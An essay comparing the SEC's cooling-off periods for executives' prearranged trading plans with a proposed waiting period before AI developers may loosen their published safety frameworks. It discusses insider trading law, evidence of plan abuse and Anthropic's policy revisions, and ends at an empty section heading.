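# Cooling-off periods for executives' trading plans as a model for AI safety commitments

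## Insider trading, prearranged trading plans and AI safety frameworks

A cooling-off period is a minimum wait between adopting or changing a plan or policy and acting under it. In December 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed such a wait on company directors and officers who trade their own company's shares under plans drawn up in advance. The SEC wanted to stop them from setting up a plan when they already knew news that the public didn't. Developers of advanced AI systems may face a similar temptation. Several publish commitments about the safeguards a dangerous model will need, but they write these commitments themselves and can change them when only they know what their next model can do.

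### Why insiders may not trade on what they know

US law has no general ban on trading with better information than the other party. The prohibition on insider trading grew out of a fraud statute, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under that section in 1942. Neither text mentions insider trading; the SEC and the courts developed the prohibition case by case. In an important 1961 decision, *Cady, Roberts & Co.*, the SEC held that a corporate insider must disclose what he knows or abstain from trading. This duty covers material nonpublic information, meaning facts that are not yet public and that a reasonable investor would consider important. An insider is someone, such as a director or officer, who owes a duty not to trade on such facts.

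The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) shows the reasoning most clearly, in a case where the defendant was not an insider. Chiarella worked for a New York financial printer, where he handled the announcements of five corporate takeover bids. The bidders left the companies' names blank or used false ones until the night of the final printing, but he deduced the targets from the rest of the text. He bought their shares, sold them once the bids became public, and made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, writing that "not every instance of financial unfairness" counts as fraud. It held that silence in a share deal is fraud only when a relationship of trust obliges the silent party to speak, and Chiarella had never had any dealings with the people who sold to him.

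A director, by contrast, must put the shareholders' welfare before his own, and he has access to the company's secrets for the company's purposes. If he sells shares to an investor who does not know that the quarter has gone badly, he profits from his position at the expense of someone to whom he owes a duty. The Court later extended liability to outsiders who betray the source of their information, such as an employer or client. An informational advantage is therefore not enough by itself to make a trade wrongful; the trader must also breach a duty. This matters for any comparison with AI, because it is much less obvious to whom an AI developer owes such a duty.

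Another justification for prohibiting insider trading is that the prohibition protects investors' confidence in the market as a whole. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) argues that people who suspect others of trading on inside information will doubt that the market is honest, whether or not they lose money themselves.

### How an executive can lawfully sell

Executives nearly always hold some material nonpublic information. Public companies publish their results, on average, within 30 days of the end of a quarter of about 90 days, so a finance chief spends much of the year knowing more about the current quarter than the market does. Yet executives often receive part of their pay in shares or options, and they may need to sell some to cover expenses such as tuition or a mortgage. They can hardly disclose the company's unfinished accounts on their own initiative,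 so applying "disclose or abstain" strictly would leave them few safe days to sell. If the price happens to fall after a sale, they may be accused of insider trading.

Until 2000 the courts also disagreed about whether a prosecutor had to show that the trader used the inside information or only that the trader knowingly possessed it when trading. Three federal appeals courts had recently reached different results. The SEC settled the question, as far as it could, with Rule 10b5-1, under which a person trades "on the basis of" material nonpublic information if he or she was aware of it when making the purchase or sale. The SEC considered it common sense that a trader who is aware of inside information when deciding to trade inevitably uses it. Some who commented on the draft wanted a softer test, under which awareness would only raise a presumption of use, but the agency preferred the clearer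 line. Courts have also applied the awareness standard to people who lacked actual knowledge because they deliberately or recklessly failed to recognize the importance or secrecy of what they had learned.

The SEC acknowledged that the awareness test alone would cover too many trades. Suppose an executive commits in March to a sale in September, and in August learns bad news. She is aware of the news on the day of the sale, but it played no part in her decision. For people in her position, the SEC created an affirmative defence, a set of facts that defeats the charge if the accused proves them. Executives don't have to qualify for it. They may sell without a plan and maintain that they knew nothing material at the time, but they then lack the protection of the defence.

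*Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* (2018), from the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the conditions as they stood before the 2022 changes. An executive had to show that, before becoming aware of the information, she had entered into a binding contract to trade, instructed another person to trade for her, or adopted a written plan. The written plan is what people usually mean by a trading plan. It had to fix the amount, price and date of the trades, or contain a formula or computer program for setting them. It could also leave those choices to someone else, such as a broker, provided that the executive kept no influence over them and that the person choosing was not aware of the information. The trade had to follow the plan. If the executive changed the amount, price or timing, or took an offsetting position in the same shares, she lost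 the defence for that trade. She also had to have entered into the plan in good faith, not as part of a scheme to evade the prohibition.

In an example from the SEC's explanation of the rule, an employee with stock options could adopt a plan to exercise them and sell the shares one month before each of her son's college tuition payments is due, with the size of each sale tied to the cost of the tuition. By the third or fourth payment, she may well know something about the company that would alarm investors. That knowledge doesn't matter, because the plan had already set when she would sell and how the size of each sale would be determined.

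Mondaq's *SEC Proposes New Rules On 10b5-1 Plans [Updated]* explained that, under the defence, the legal test for a properly established plan is what the insider knew on the day they adopted it, not on the day of the trade.

### The gap in the 2000 rule

The SEC's 2000 rule set no minimum time between adopting a trading plan and trading under it. An executive could do both on the same day, as the agency's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) pointed out when the rule was amended.

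When an executive sells soon after signing a trading plan, the difficulty is proving what she knew when she signed. If she knew nothing material, a quick sale wrongs no one, and if she did, the defence fails however long she waits. The SEC observed that insiders are often aware of material nonpublic information, and that an outside party can hardly determine whether a particular insider was free of it on a particular day. The accused must prove the defence, but only once someone has noticed the trade, suspected it and brought a case, and a signed and dated plan makes a sale look routine. If months separate the signature from the sale, the plan is some evidence that the decision came before the news, but a plan signed a few hours before the sale is very little evidence, because signing and selling are then in effect one decision.

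The SEC cited a survey finding that, by 2015, insiders at 51% of S&P 500 companies were using prearranged trading plans. It also cited research by David Larcker and colleagues on sales under these plans between January 2016 and May 2020. Trades within 30 days of a plan's adoption were about 50% larger than trades six months or more after it. This only suggests misuse, since an executive who suddenly needed cash would also sell soon and sell a lot. The researchers also found that when a plan produced a trade before that quarter's results came out, the sale tended to precede a considerable fall in the share price. That is harder to explain by a need for cash, which does not predict bad earnings. Still, a pattern across many executives cannot establish what any one of them knew.

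The rule's second weakness was that an insider could cancel a plan while holding material nonpublic information, because, as Mondaq noted, a cancellation is not itself a purchase or sale. She could therefore adopt several plans without such information, wait for news, and cancel the ones that had turned out badly. The SEC added a cooling-off period and other conditions in 2022 with both weaknesses in mind.

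### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy stating which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Other developers have published similar documents.

Most of the content of an AI safety framework is conditional. The developer describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and commits to having particular safeguards in place if a model reaches the threshold. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had one threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model reached certain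 thresholds, the company had to adopt stricter standards. The safeguards it planned for these standards included classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to guard against misuse, and tighter control over access to the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, to guard against theft.

The developer both writes and amends this document. Anthropic lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026, and calls the policy a living document that it expects to keep changing. It logs the changes publicly and, for four of the eight versions, supplies a marked-up copy showing them. Some revisions affect the thresholds. In April 2026 the company reworded its threshold for AI research and development after readers found the wording unclear, and in May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better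 track the threat model of concern". In the log, each amended version takes effect on the date of the entry that describes it, with no waiting period.

The developer also judges whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from its management, has been able to request external review of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. But the test results still originate inside the company, and the marked-up copy of a new threshold doesn't show which results the drafters had seen.

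Outsiders rely on safety frameworks largely because they have little else to go on, since they cannot test a model that the developer has not released. They can at least learn from a framework what the developer says it will do if the tests come out badly, and later compare its conduct with that text. This may matter to a business choosing a supplier, a legislator considering whether a statute is necessary, or an engineer deciding where to work. Their reliance makes sense only if the developer settled the terms before it knew whether they would help or hurt it. As with the tuition plan, the promise is valuable to others because it was made early.

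Developers still have good reasons to change a framework. The first draft of a threshold may describe the danger badly, a test may measure the wrong thing, and a safeguard may prove useless. Loosening a framework, so that developers can do something the earlier version forbade or delayed, is a problem mainly when they privately know that the earlier version is about to restrict them. A later section discusses whether any developer has done this. The case below is invented.

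### Two hypothetical cases

A listed company's quarter ends on 31 March, and it will publish its results on 28 April. On 24 March the finance chief sees draft figures showing that sales have fallen far below what investors expect. The next morning she adopts a trading plan instructing her broker to sell 40,000 of her shares at the market price that afternoon. The broker sells them at $50 each. After the results come out, the price drops to $38, so she has avoided a loss of $480,000, which the buyers bear instead. If questioned, she can show a dated, written plan and say that she had already been planning to use the money for a house.

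An AI developer's safety framework bars the company from selling a model that scores 50% or more on a test of biological knowledge until it has installed stricter safeguards, which would take four months. On 3 June, staff run the test on an unreleased model due for launch on 1 July, and it scores 58%. On 5 June, the company publishes a new version of the framework that raises the threshold to 70%, and says that the old figure overstated the danger. It launches the model on schedule with the existing safeguards. The company has complied with the framework in force at launch, and the public learns of the 58% score on launch day, if at all.

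The finance chief may really have been buying a house, and the old threshold may really have been too low. An outsider cannot tell, because in each case the person who knew the news also chose the terms and acted on them before anyone else could learn it. But the finance chief broke the law if she was aware of the figures, whatever she meant to do with the money, and her gain came from identifiable buyers to whom she owed a duty. The developer revised its own document, and the people it may have endangered are harder to identify. The finance chief's figures will also come out on 28 April whatever she does, while the developer's test score has no set release date.

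The SEC responded to the first case by requiring the executive to wait before trading. This raises the question of whether a compulsory wait between loosening a safety framework and acting under the looser version would protect the people who rely on the framework without delaying developers who have sound reasons for the change.

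## What the SEC changed in 2022

### The evidence of abuse

For about 15 years before the SEC acted, researchers had been finding signs that executives misused trading plans. Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, compared executives who traded under plans with colleagues who traded without them. Although a plan fixes trades in advance, executives who used plans timed their sales better. Their sales tended to follow good performance by the company and precede bad performance, and they earned larger abnormal returns than their colleagues. (Abnormal returns are measured against a market benchmark, and a seller gains when the shares lag the market after the sale.) Mondaq gives figures from a December 2006 draft, which covered more than 100,000 trades by over 3,000 executives at almost 1,250 companies. Trades under plans beat the market by more than 6% over six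 months, against 1.9% for executives at the same companies who traded without plans.

The SEC noted that Jagolinzer found evidence that executives cancelled planned sales before their shares rose. Share prices sometimes fall back after a good run, which can make an executive who sold look well informed, but this doesn't explain the cancellations. Bad news also tended to come after executives adopted a plan, an average of 72 days later.

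*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) examined the gap between adopting a plan and trading under it by matching sales that insiders had reported on Form 144, a notice of a proposed sale, to the dates the plans were adopted. The sample contained 20,595 plans and 55,287 sales worth $105.3 billion, according to Vega Economics (2021), a consultancy that lists one of the researchers among its experts. The researchers identified three warning signs: a short gap before the first trade, a plan with only one trade, and a trade before the company announced results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that 38% of plans adopted in a given quarter had a trade before that quarter's earnings announcement.

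Across all plans, sales made within 60 days of adoption were abnormally profitable on average. For plans with a single trade, about half of the sample, the pattern lasted 120 days or more. According to Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't determine whether any particular insider had traded on material nonpublic information.

In June 2022, while the SEC was considering its final rule, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis by Tom McGinty and Mark Maremont of stock sales under trading plans. About a fifth of the sales took place within 60 days of a plan's adoption, and those sellers made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months. Some sold on the day they adopted the plan. Because share prices rise more often than they fall, sellers with no inside knowledge would normally expect to gain a little by waiting.

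Investors had asked for a compulsory delay long before this. In January 2013 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, petitioned the SEC to tighten the rules for trading plans. Mondaq's *U.S. SEC Proposes Amendments Regarding Rule 10b5-1 Plans And Related Disclosures* recounts that the SEC's head of enforcement had promised to investigate the plans in 2007. The SEC waited almost nine years after the petition to propose a rule. By then three senators had called for a delay of four to six months, and the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had recommended four months. Mondaq reported that the commissioners voted unanimously for the proposal in December 2021. The SEC received more than 160 comment letters on it, and the final rule took effect on 27 February 2023.

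### How long directors and officers must wait

The 2022 amendments made the affirmative defence to insider trading harder to obtain but did not change the prohibition itself. A director or officer now qualifies only if her plan rules out trading until the later of two dates: 90 days after she adopts the plan, or two business days after the company files its results for the quarter in which she adopted it. The wait never exceeds 120 days, even if the company files late.

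The SEC counts results as disclosed when the company files its quarterly report (Form 10-Q) or annual report (Form 10-K). Most companies announce their earnings earlier, and some commenters argued that investors learn nothing new from the later filing. The SEC disagreed, citing research in which share prices also moved when companies filed the full report, although it acknowledged older work in which prices reacted only to annual reports. It added the two business days to give investors time to study the figures, because otherwise an executive might sell within minutes of their release.

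The table shows the formula applied to a company that ends its quarter on 31 March 2026 and files its results on Tuesday 5 May. Two business days after the filing is 7 May.

| Plan adopted | 90 days after adoption | Two business days after filing | 120 days after adoption | Earliest trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 5 April | 7 May (day 122) | 5 May | 5 May |
| 20 January | 20 April | 7 May (day 107) | 20 May | 7 May |
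| 20 February | 21 May | 7 May (day 76) | 20 June | 21 May |

For the plan adopted on 5 January, the later of the two dates is 7 May, which is day 122, so the 120-day cap moves the start to 5 May. The executive may then trade on the day the company files, and investors lose the two business days between the filing and the first trade. At this company the cap matters only for plans adopted in the first six days of January. An executive who adopts a plan on or after 6 February waits 90 days, because that period ends on or after the second business day following the filing.

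The finance chief in the earlier example, who signed on 25 March and sold that afternoon at $50, would have to wait until 23 June to sell under the amended rule. By then the results would have been public for eight weeks, and if the price was still $38, she would have gained nothing by signing when she did.

Other insiders, such as employees below officer rank, have to wait 30 days. Some commenters wanted the same period for everyone, because these insiders may also know material nonpublic information. The SEC agreed that they often do, but thought a long delay would hurt employees who have fewer other sources of cash. It imposed no wait on companies buying back their own shares.

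### Changing or cancelling a plan

The SEC treats a modification, meaning a change to the amount, price or timing of the trades, as the end of the old plan and the adoption of a new one, which restarts the cooling-off period. Otherwise the period would achieve little, because an executive could adopt a plan, wait and then rewrite the terms. Changing a formula or computer program that affects the amount, price or timing also restarts the period. An executive can update her account details or adjust the number of shares for a stock split without restarting it. She can also replace her broker, provided that the new one receives identical instructions. If she has contracts with several brokers, she may treat them as one plan, but then a modification to one contract counts as a modification to all of them.

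Suppose the executive who adopted her plan on 5 January decides on 20 April to sell 30,000 shares instead of 20,000. She has waited 105 days and was due to start selling on 5 May. The SEC now treats her as having adopted a new plan on 20 April. Ninety days from then is 19 July. If the company files its results for the quarter ending 30 June on 4 August, two business days later is 6 August, day 108, which is within the cap. Her first sale is therefore delayed by three months, from 5 May to 6 August.

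If she had made the change on 2 April, the 120-day cap would have fallen on 31 July, and she could have sold four days before the company filed its report. The cap therefore allows a trade before the report, although the market may already have the main figures from the earnings announcement.

The National Association of Manufacturers asked the SEC not to require a new cooling-off period after a modification to a trading plan. The agency refused, because an executive who learned that good news was coming could raise the price at which her plan would sell.

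Termination, or cancelling a plan early, is harder to deal with because an insider who calls off a sale hasn't traded. The SEC let insiders cancel without waiting or certifying that they had no inside information, but it made cancellation more conspicuous and less useful. The company must disclose that a director or officer has terminated a plan, and that person must go through another cooling-off period to get the defence for a new one. If insiders cancel a plan and soon afterwards trade outside any plan, that sequence may help show that they used inside information.

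An insider also can't avoid the new cooling-off period by keeping a second plan in reserve. The rule lets her adopt a plan that will start when her current one ends, but if she cancels the current one early, the replacement must not begin trading until a full cooling-off period has passed since the cancellation. In the SEC's example, an employee subject to the 30-day period has one plan that runs until 31 May 2023 and another that starts on 1 June. If he cancels the first plan on 15 May, he loses the defence for the second, because 1 June is only 17 days later. He would have kept the defence if the second plan had started on 1 July.

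### The other conditions

A director or officer must also certify in the plan that she is not aware of material nonpublic information and is adopting the plan in good faith. The securities law committee of the Maryland State Bar objected, arguing that the defence should also cover an executive who has such information when she signs, as long as it is public or no longer material by the time of the trade. The SEC replied that an executive can judge what she knows when she signs but often can't predict when her colleagues will publish it.

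The old rule required insiders to act in good faith only when they entered into a plan. They must now act in good faith towards the plan for as long as it lasts. The SEC had in mind executives who delay bad news until after a planned sale or bring forward good news, and people who modify or cancel plans to evade the rule. It first proposed that a plan be "operated in good faith", but many law firms found this unclear, and some thought it might refer to the broker. The final wording makes clear that the duty falls on the insider.

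The SEC also limited insiders to one plan at a time for trades on the open market, whatever class of the company's securities it covers. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and an executive who knows nothing material adopts three plans, to sell at $55, $60 and $65. Six months later she learns of a takeover bid that will probably lift the price to $70, so she cancels the plans to sell at $55 and $60. The remaining plan has satisfied the cooling-off period, but she used inside information to choose it. Because of cases like this, the SEC rejected several commenters' argument that the cooling-off period made a limit on overlapping plans unnecessary. The limit excludes plans that sell just enough shares to pay the tax when a share award vests, because the insider controls neither the date nor the amount.

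Insiders may also use the defence for only one single-trade plan in any 12 months. The SEC relied on Larcker and colleagues, who found that single-trade plans avoided losses even when the trade came more than 120 days after adoption. A longer wait might not have solved the problem. The SEC still allowed one such plan a year for people with a one-off need for cash. Two law firms, Cravath and Davis Polk, predicted that insiders would get round the limit by splitting a sale in two. The SEC thought this was less attractive than it sounds, because an executive who spreads her sales over several days must report the early ones publicly, and the price may fall before she sells the rest.

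The remaining changes concern disclosure. Every quarter, companies must report whether any director or officer has adopted, modified or terminated a trading plan, and describe its main terms except the price. They must also disclose their insider trading policies once a year, and insiders who report a trade must tick a box if they made it under a plan. In 2007 the SEC's head of enforcement complained that companies sometimes announced a plan but not its later modification or termination. Daniel Taylor, one of Larcker's co-authors, argued in Knowledge at Wharton that anyone adopting a plan should "just disclose everything."

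### Why a fixed delay

Outsiders could seldom check whether an executive had inside information when she adopted a trading plan, and the SEC noted that some insiders might take advantage of this. Even with better investigations, the agency would still have had to reconstruct what each executive knew on the day she signed. A waiting period reduces the value of that information even if nobody discovers that she had it.

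The SEC drew some support from the fact that many companies already imposed a cooling-off period on their executives, although the length varied. The agency inferred that these companies had found that a general delay balanced precision, cost and investor confidence better than trying to identify each executive who held inside information. Because the companies chose a delay voluntarily, their practice is fairly good evidence that it is practical. It is weaker evidence that their delays were long enough, because a company might prefer a short period that satisfies its lawyers without annoying its executives.

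A fixed delay holds up an executive who has no inside information for as long as one who has a great deal. One law firm asked for an exception for insiders in financial hardship, such as an unexpected debt, and the SEC declined. The exception would have required someone to examine each applicant's assets and obligations, and executives would no longer have known in advance whether they qualified for the defence. The SEC had chosen a fixed period largely to avoid such inquiries.

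The delay also works only if the information becomes public or loses its importance before the wait is over. It suits quarterly results, because companies must publish them by a set date. But merger talks may last much longer than 120 days, and an executive who adopted a plan while aware of them could still sell before the announcement. In such cases the SEC must rely on the certificate and ordinary insider trading law, with the same problem of proof as before.

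### The dispute over length

The SEC originally proposed a flat 120-day cooling-off period for directors and officers. It chose 120 days so that the period would end after the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan and, in most cases, after the company announced that quarter's results. Trade unions, the Council of Institutional Investors and the association of state securities regulators supported the proposal. Four senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, wanted 180 days.

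Many companies and law firms accepted a cooling-off period in principle but thought 120 days was too long. They warned that executives would stop using plans and instead sell during the short periods when company policy lets insiders trade freely. Many insider sales would then fall in the same few weeks, which could make share prices more volatile. Several of these critics proposed 30 days, which they described as common practice. Others wanted to link the wait to the company's results. A committee of the American Bar Association, for example, suggested the earlier of 60 days or one business day after the earnings release.

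The SEC pointed out that if the wait ended with the next results, an executive who adopted a plan just before them might trade two or three days later. That executive may also know about news other than earnings, such as a merger or the departure of a senior colleague. The agency cited research by Henderson and colleagues in which 25% of observed price changes came from company news other than earnings. It therefore kept a minimum of 90 days for all executives, but agreed that 120 days would sometimes be longer than necessary.

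The SEC admitted that academic studies gave no precise estimate of the right length for a cooling-off period. Larcker and colleagues thought their data supported four to six months, but they had not considered whether this would still hold if the SEC also restricted single-trade plans, where the abnormal returns lasted longest. The *Wall Street Journal* analysis found abnormal returns over 60 days with all three of its statistical methods, and over 90 days with two of them. A 2016 study by Taylan Mavruk and Nejat Seyhun suggested that insiders' information kept its value for three to six months. Jagolinzer's results are a problem for every proposed length, because insiders in his data were still earning abnormal returns after their fifth planned trade, over a period of 350 days. Together, these studies support a wait of at least 60 days much more strongly than they support any particular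 longer period. The evidence was against the critics who asked for 30 days, but the choice between 90 and 120 days was largely a judgement about how much delay executives would tolerate.

The SEC expected most executives to tolerate 90 days. A plan helps executives defend themselves in court, and at many companies it is their only way to sell during the long periods when insiders may not otherwise trade. The compromise also did not give every executive the full reduction from 120 days to 90. At the company in the table, an executive who adopts a plan on 5 January still waits 120 days, and one who adopts it on 20 January waits 107. Only those who adopt a plan on or after 6 February get the full reduction.

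### Proposals to change the reporting rules

The SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to the cooling-off period itself. Under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, however, it is rewriting much of what public companies must disclose, including a requirement added in 2022 to report share options granted to executives shortly before or after the company released important news. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026), the SEC proposed on 13 November 2026 to drop this requirement and will take comments until 19 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) adds that the SEC is preparing a further proposal on governance disclosures in Regulation S-K. The same regulation requires quarterly reporting of trading plans, so that rule could come under review as well.

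A proposal of 5 May 2026 matters more for the waiting period, because the formula depends on quarterly filings. Companies could choose to replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The form would be due within 40 or 45 days of the half-year's end, depending on the company's size and status. Atkins argued, in a statement carried by Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026), that the present rules stop companies and investors from deciding how often companies should report. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), by four accounting professors, contends that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.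 The public comment period had closed by September, according to Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, but the plan was still a proposal in late November. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final versions of some of the SEC's main proposals in early 2027.

EIN Presswire's *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework* notes that Form 10-S would include the disclosures about insiders' trading plans. If a company switched to half-yearly reporting, its regular reports would therefore disclose new or cancelled plans only twice a year. The proposal would also make technical changes to many rules that refer to quarterly reporting. If the SEC left the 120-day cap as it is, the cooling-off period would often end before the results came out. For example, if the finance chief's company reported half-yearly and filed on 7 August, and she adopted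 her plan on 25 March as before, the cap would let her sell from 23 July. The buyers would still not know about the fall in sales unless the company had already announced the figures, either voluntarily or because its stock exchange required it. Nasdaq currently requires companies to give shareholders quarterly figures.

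## The case for a cooling-off period before AI commitments are loosened

An AI developer that loosens its safety framework can profit from private knowledge, much as an executive who signs a trading plan can. The case for making the developer wait builds on the SEC's reasoning about executives, which dealt only with shares.

### What the developer knows first

A developer may know much about a model before anyone tests it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues for sharing a model's expected capabilities, and whether it is likely to cross a risk threshold, before training begins. Developers can estimate these because a model's performance depends fairly predictably on the computing power and data used to train it. A company may therefore have expected the result of a biological knowledge test for months before staff run it on the finished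 model.

Outsiders learn about a model's capabilities much later than its developer does. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released. It has to cover a model in internal use only if that model poses a significantly greater risk than earlier ones of acting against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high, or of automating research. An internal model that is much better only at biology doesn't have to be included. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so even with regular reports, the public might first hear of a worrying biology score on launch day.

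### Why motive is a poor test

Suppose a journalist wants to show that the developer in the earlier example raised its threshold from 50% to 70% to launch on time. The timing looks suspicious, since the test was on 3 June and the amendment on 5 June. But the developer could reply that the test showed the old threshold was too low, because biologists read the model's answers and found nothing that a student couldn't get from a textbook. This may well be true. A test result can give a developer a legitimate reason to revise a threshold, whereas knowing that sales have collapsed never gives an executive a legitimate reason to sell before the public finds out. The same score may give the developer both an honest and a dishonest reason to raise the threshold, and the people who made the decision may not be sure which mattered more.

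Real revisions are no easier to interpret. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, having just completed a round three days late. It said that the shorter interval led to rushed work and that the delay had let its teams test the models better. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that missed the deadline, and a reader cannot tell how much the missed deadline influenced the change.

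Anthropic has already adopted a standard based on motive for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It promises to try not to make these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". An outsider could check this only by finding out why the company had changed a goal.

With a fixed delay, nobody has to settle that question. If the looser threshold cannot take effect for 90 days, the developer cannot use it for a July launch, whatever it knew or intended on 5 June. Outsiders need only compare the date the developer published the new text with the date it first relied on that text. How much of the developer's advantage disappears depends on how long its private knowledge stays valuable, which a later section examines.

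### What an honest developer loses

The 90-day wait costs a developer money only if the old text stops it from doing something it would otherwise have done in that time. If postponing a launch would cost $100 million, a developer that sees a 5% chance of a model reaching the old threshold during the wait faces an expected cost of $5 million, while one that already has such a model ready to launch faces the full $100 million. The delay therefore costs most when a developer is about to use the amendment, and no one has to identify those cases in advance.

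A developer can also reduce the burden of a waiting period by publishing its proposed changes earlier. Anthropic announced the rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. The main justification for it was that Anthropic would fall behind less careful competitors if it stopped to install safeguards and they did not. That problem was not new, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the company could probably have published a draft three months sooner.

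If Anthropic had instead published on the same day and then waited, the new version would have taken effect on 25 May. Williams and Freund note that the company weakened its commitments about future safeguards but did not lower any already in place. The wait would therefore have mattered only if a model had reached one of the old thresholds before 25 May. This was a real possibility, since Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. Outsiders would most want the old commitment to remain in force if a model did reach a threshold.

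A cooling-off period would still hurt some honest developers. A developer that discovers a real mistake in a threshold a week before a launch would have to wait as long as one that made the mistake up.

### Translating the SEC's provisions

The table gives a possible equivalent for each of the main conditions the SEC set for directors and officers. It keeps the 90-day minimum for comparison, although the SEC set it with company news such as mergers and executives' departures in mind.

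| Condition for an executive's trading plan | Equivalent for a safety framework |
|---|---|
| The wait starts when she adopts the plan | The wait starts when the developer publishes the amended text |
| She waits at least 90 days | The developer waits at least 90 days |
| She also waits until two business days after the company files its quarterly results | The developer also waits until 30 days after it publishes capability evaluations of the models affected |
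| The wait never exceeds 120 days | No maximum |
| A change to amount, price or timing counts as a modification | A change to thresholds, safeguards or evaluation schedules counts if it loosens them |
| A modification restarts the wait | Any further loosening restarts the wait |
| She certifies that she is not aware of material nonpublic information | A senior officer signs a statement about unreleased models |
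| She may have only one plan at a time | The developer may have only one loosening amendment pending |
| She may use one single-trade plan in 12 months | The developer may grant one exemption for a single model in 12 months |
| She may cancel a plan at once, but a new plan needs a new wait | The developer may withdraw an amendment at once, but a new one needs a new wait |
| She must act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts | The developer must not time evaluations or announcements to evade the wait |

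The wait has to start on the day a change is published because outsiders cannot check when a board approved it. The list of changes that start the wait would suit most developers' frameworks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares a dozen of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the elements they share include capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting a planned release. Correcting a typo would not start the wait.

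The equivalent departs from the SEC's figures in two places. Two business days may be enough to read a set of accounts, but evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities take longer to assess. A more realistic guide is the 30 days that Anthropic gives the outside experts who review its Risk Reports to publish their comments after receiving a report. The equivalent also has no 120-day maximum. The SEC's maximum protects executives whose company might file its results late, a delay they may not control. A developer publishes its own evaluations, so it doesn't need that protection, and a maximum would let it keep the results secret until the cooling-off period ran out.

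The signed statement is the hardest provision to adapt to AI commitments. An executive who has inside information cannot sign it, so she cannot adopt a plan that qualifies for the defence. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a company could never correct a threshold in response to its own test results. A better equivalent would follow the older duty to disclose inside information or abstain from trading. An officer would either state that the company knows of no unreleased model that the change would help, or name the model and give its scores. The statement should also cover models still in training, since the developer can often roughly predict their capabilities. Someone with access to the computing power and training data figures could check whether the stated predictions were reasonable.

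The limit on pending amendments closes a loophole like the one executives found with overlapping trading plans. Without the limit, a developer could publish a looser threshold every month and withdraw each one shortly before it took effect, unless the developer needed it for a new model.

The SEC's rule is an awkward model in one respect, because AI developers are companies and the SEC exempted companies trading in their own shares. It had proposed a 30-day wait for them, but many commenters objected that this would disrupt share buybacks, and some said that the SEC had no evidence of abuse. The agency put off the decision, while acknowledging that companies can do significant harm with inside information because they trade in such large quantities. The objection about buybacks has no obvious counterpart in AI, but critics could still object that there is no evidence of abuse, and whether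 they would be right depends on what developers have done.

### Why tightening should take effect at once

The SEC restarts the wait whether an executive raises her selling price or lowers it, because she could use either change to exploit inside information. But a developer can't use private knowledge to bring a launch forward by tightening its framework, because tightening gives it no new permission. The developer should also be able to bind itself to a new safeguard the same day a test reveals a risk that the framework overlooked, because delay could be dangerous.

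Restarting the wait for every change would also make ordinary maintenance impossible. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. If each one had restarted a 90-day wait for the whole document, none of the changes would have taken effect until 6 October at the earliest.

Someone must therefore decide which changes are loosenings, a question the SEC avoided by treating changes in either direction the same way. The July 2026 amendments show why this is difficult. They tighten Anthropic's commitments by requiring it to disclose, at least in general terms, when it has removed material from the public version of a Risk Report. But they also require it to share completely unredacted reports with only 200 or more employees, when previously all staff with regular clearance were entitled to them. The translated rule would let this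 loosening take effect immediately because it does not affect a threshold, safeguard or evaluation schedule.

The third change is harder to classify. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research to make clear that a model does not cross it if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and the revision may only state what it always meant. But a reader of the earlier text could reasonably have thought that such a model would cross the threshold. A workable test is whether the new text permits something that a reasonable reader would have thought the old text forbade or delayed. If it does, the change would go through the cooling-off period. A developer with no model near the threshold would lose very little by waiting in doubtful cases.

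### One amendment from publication to effect

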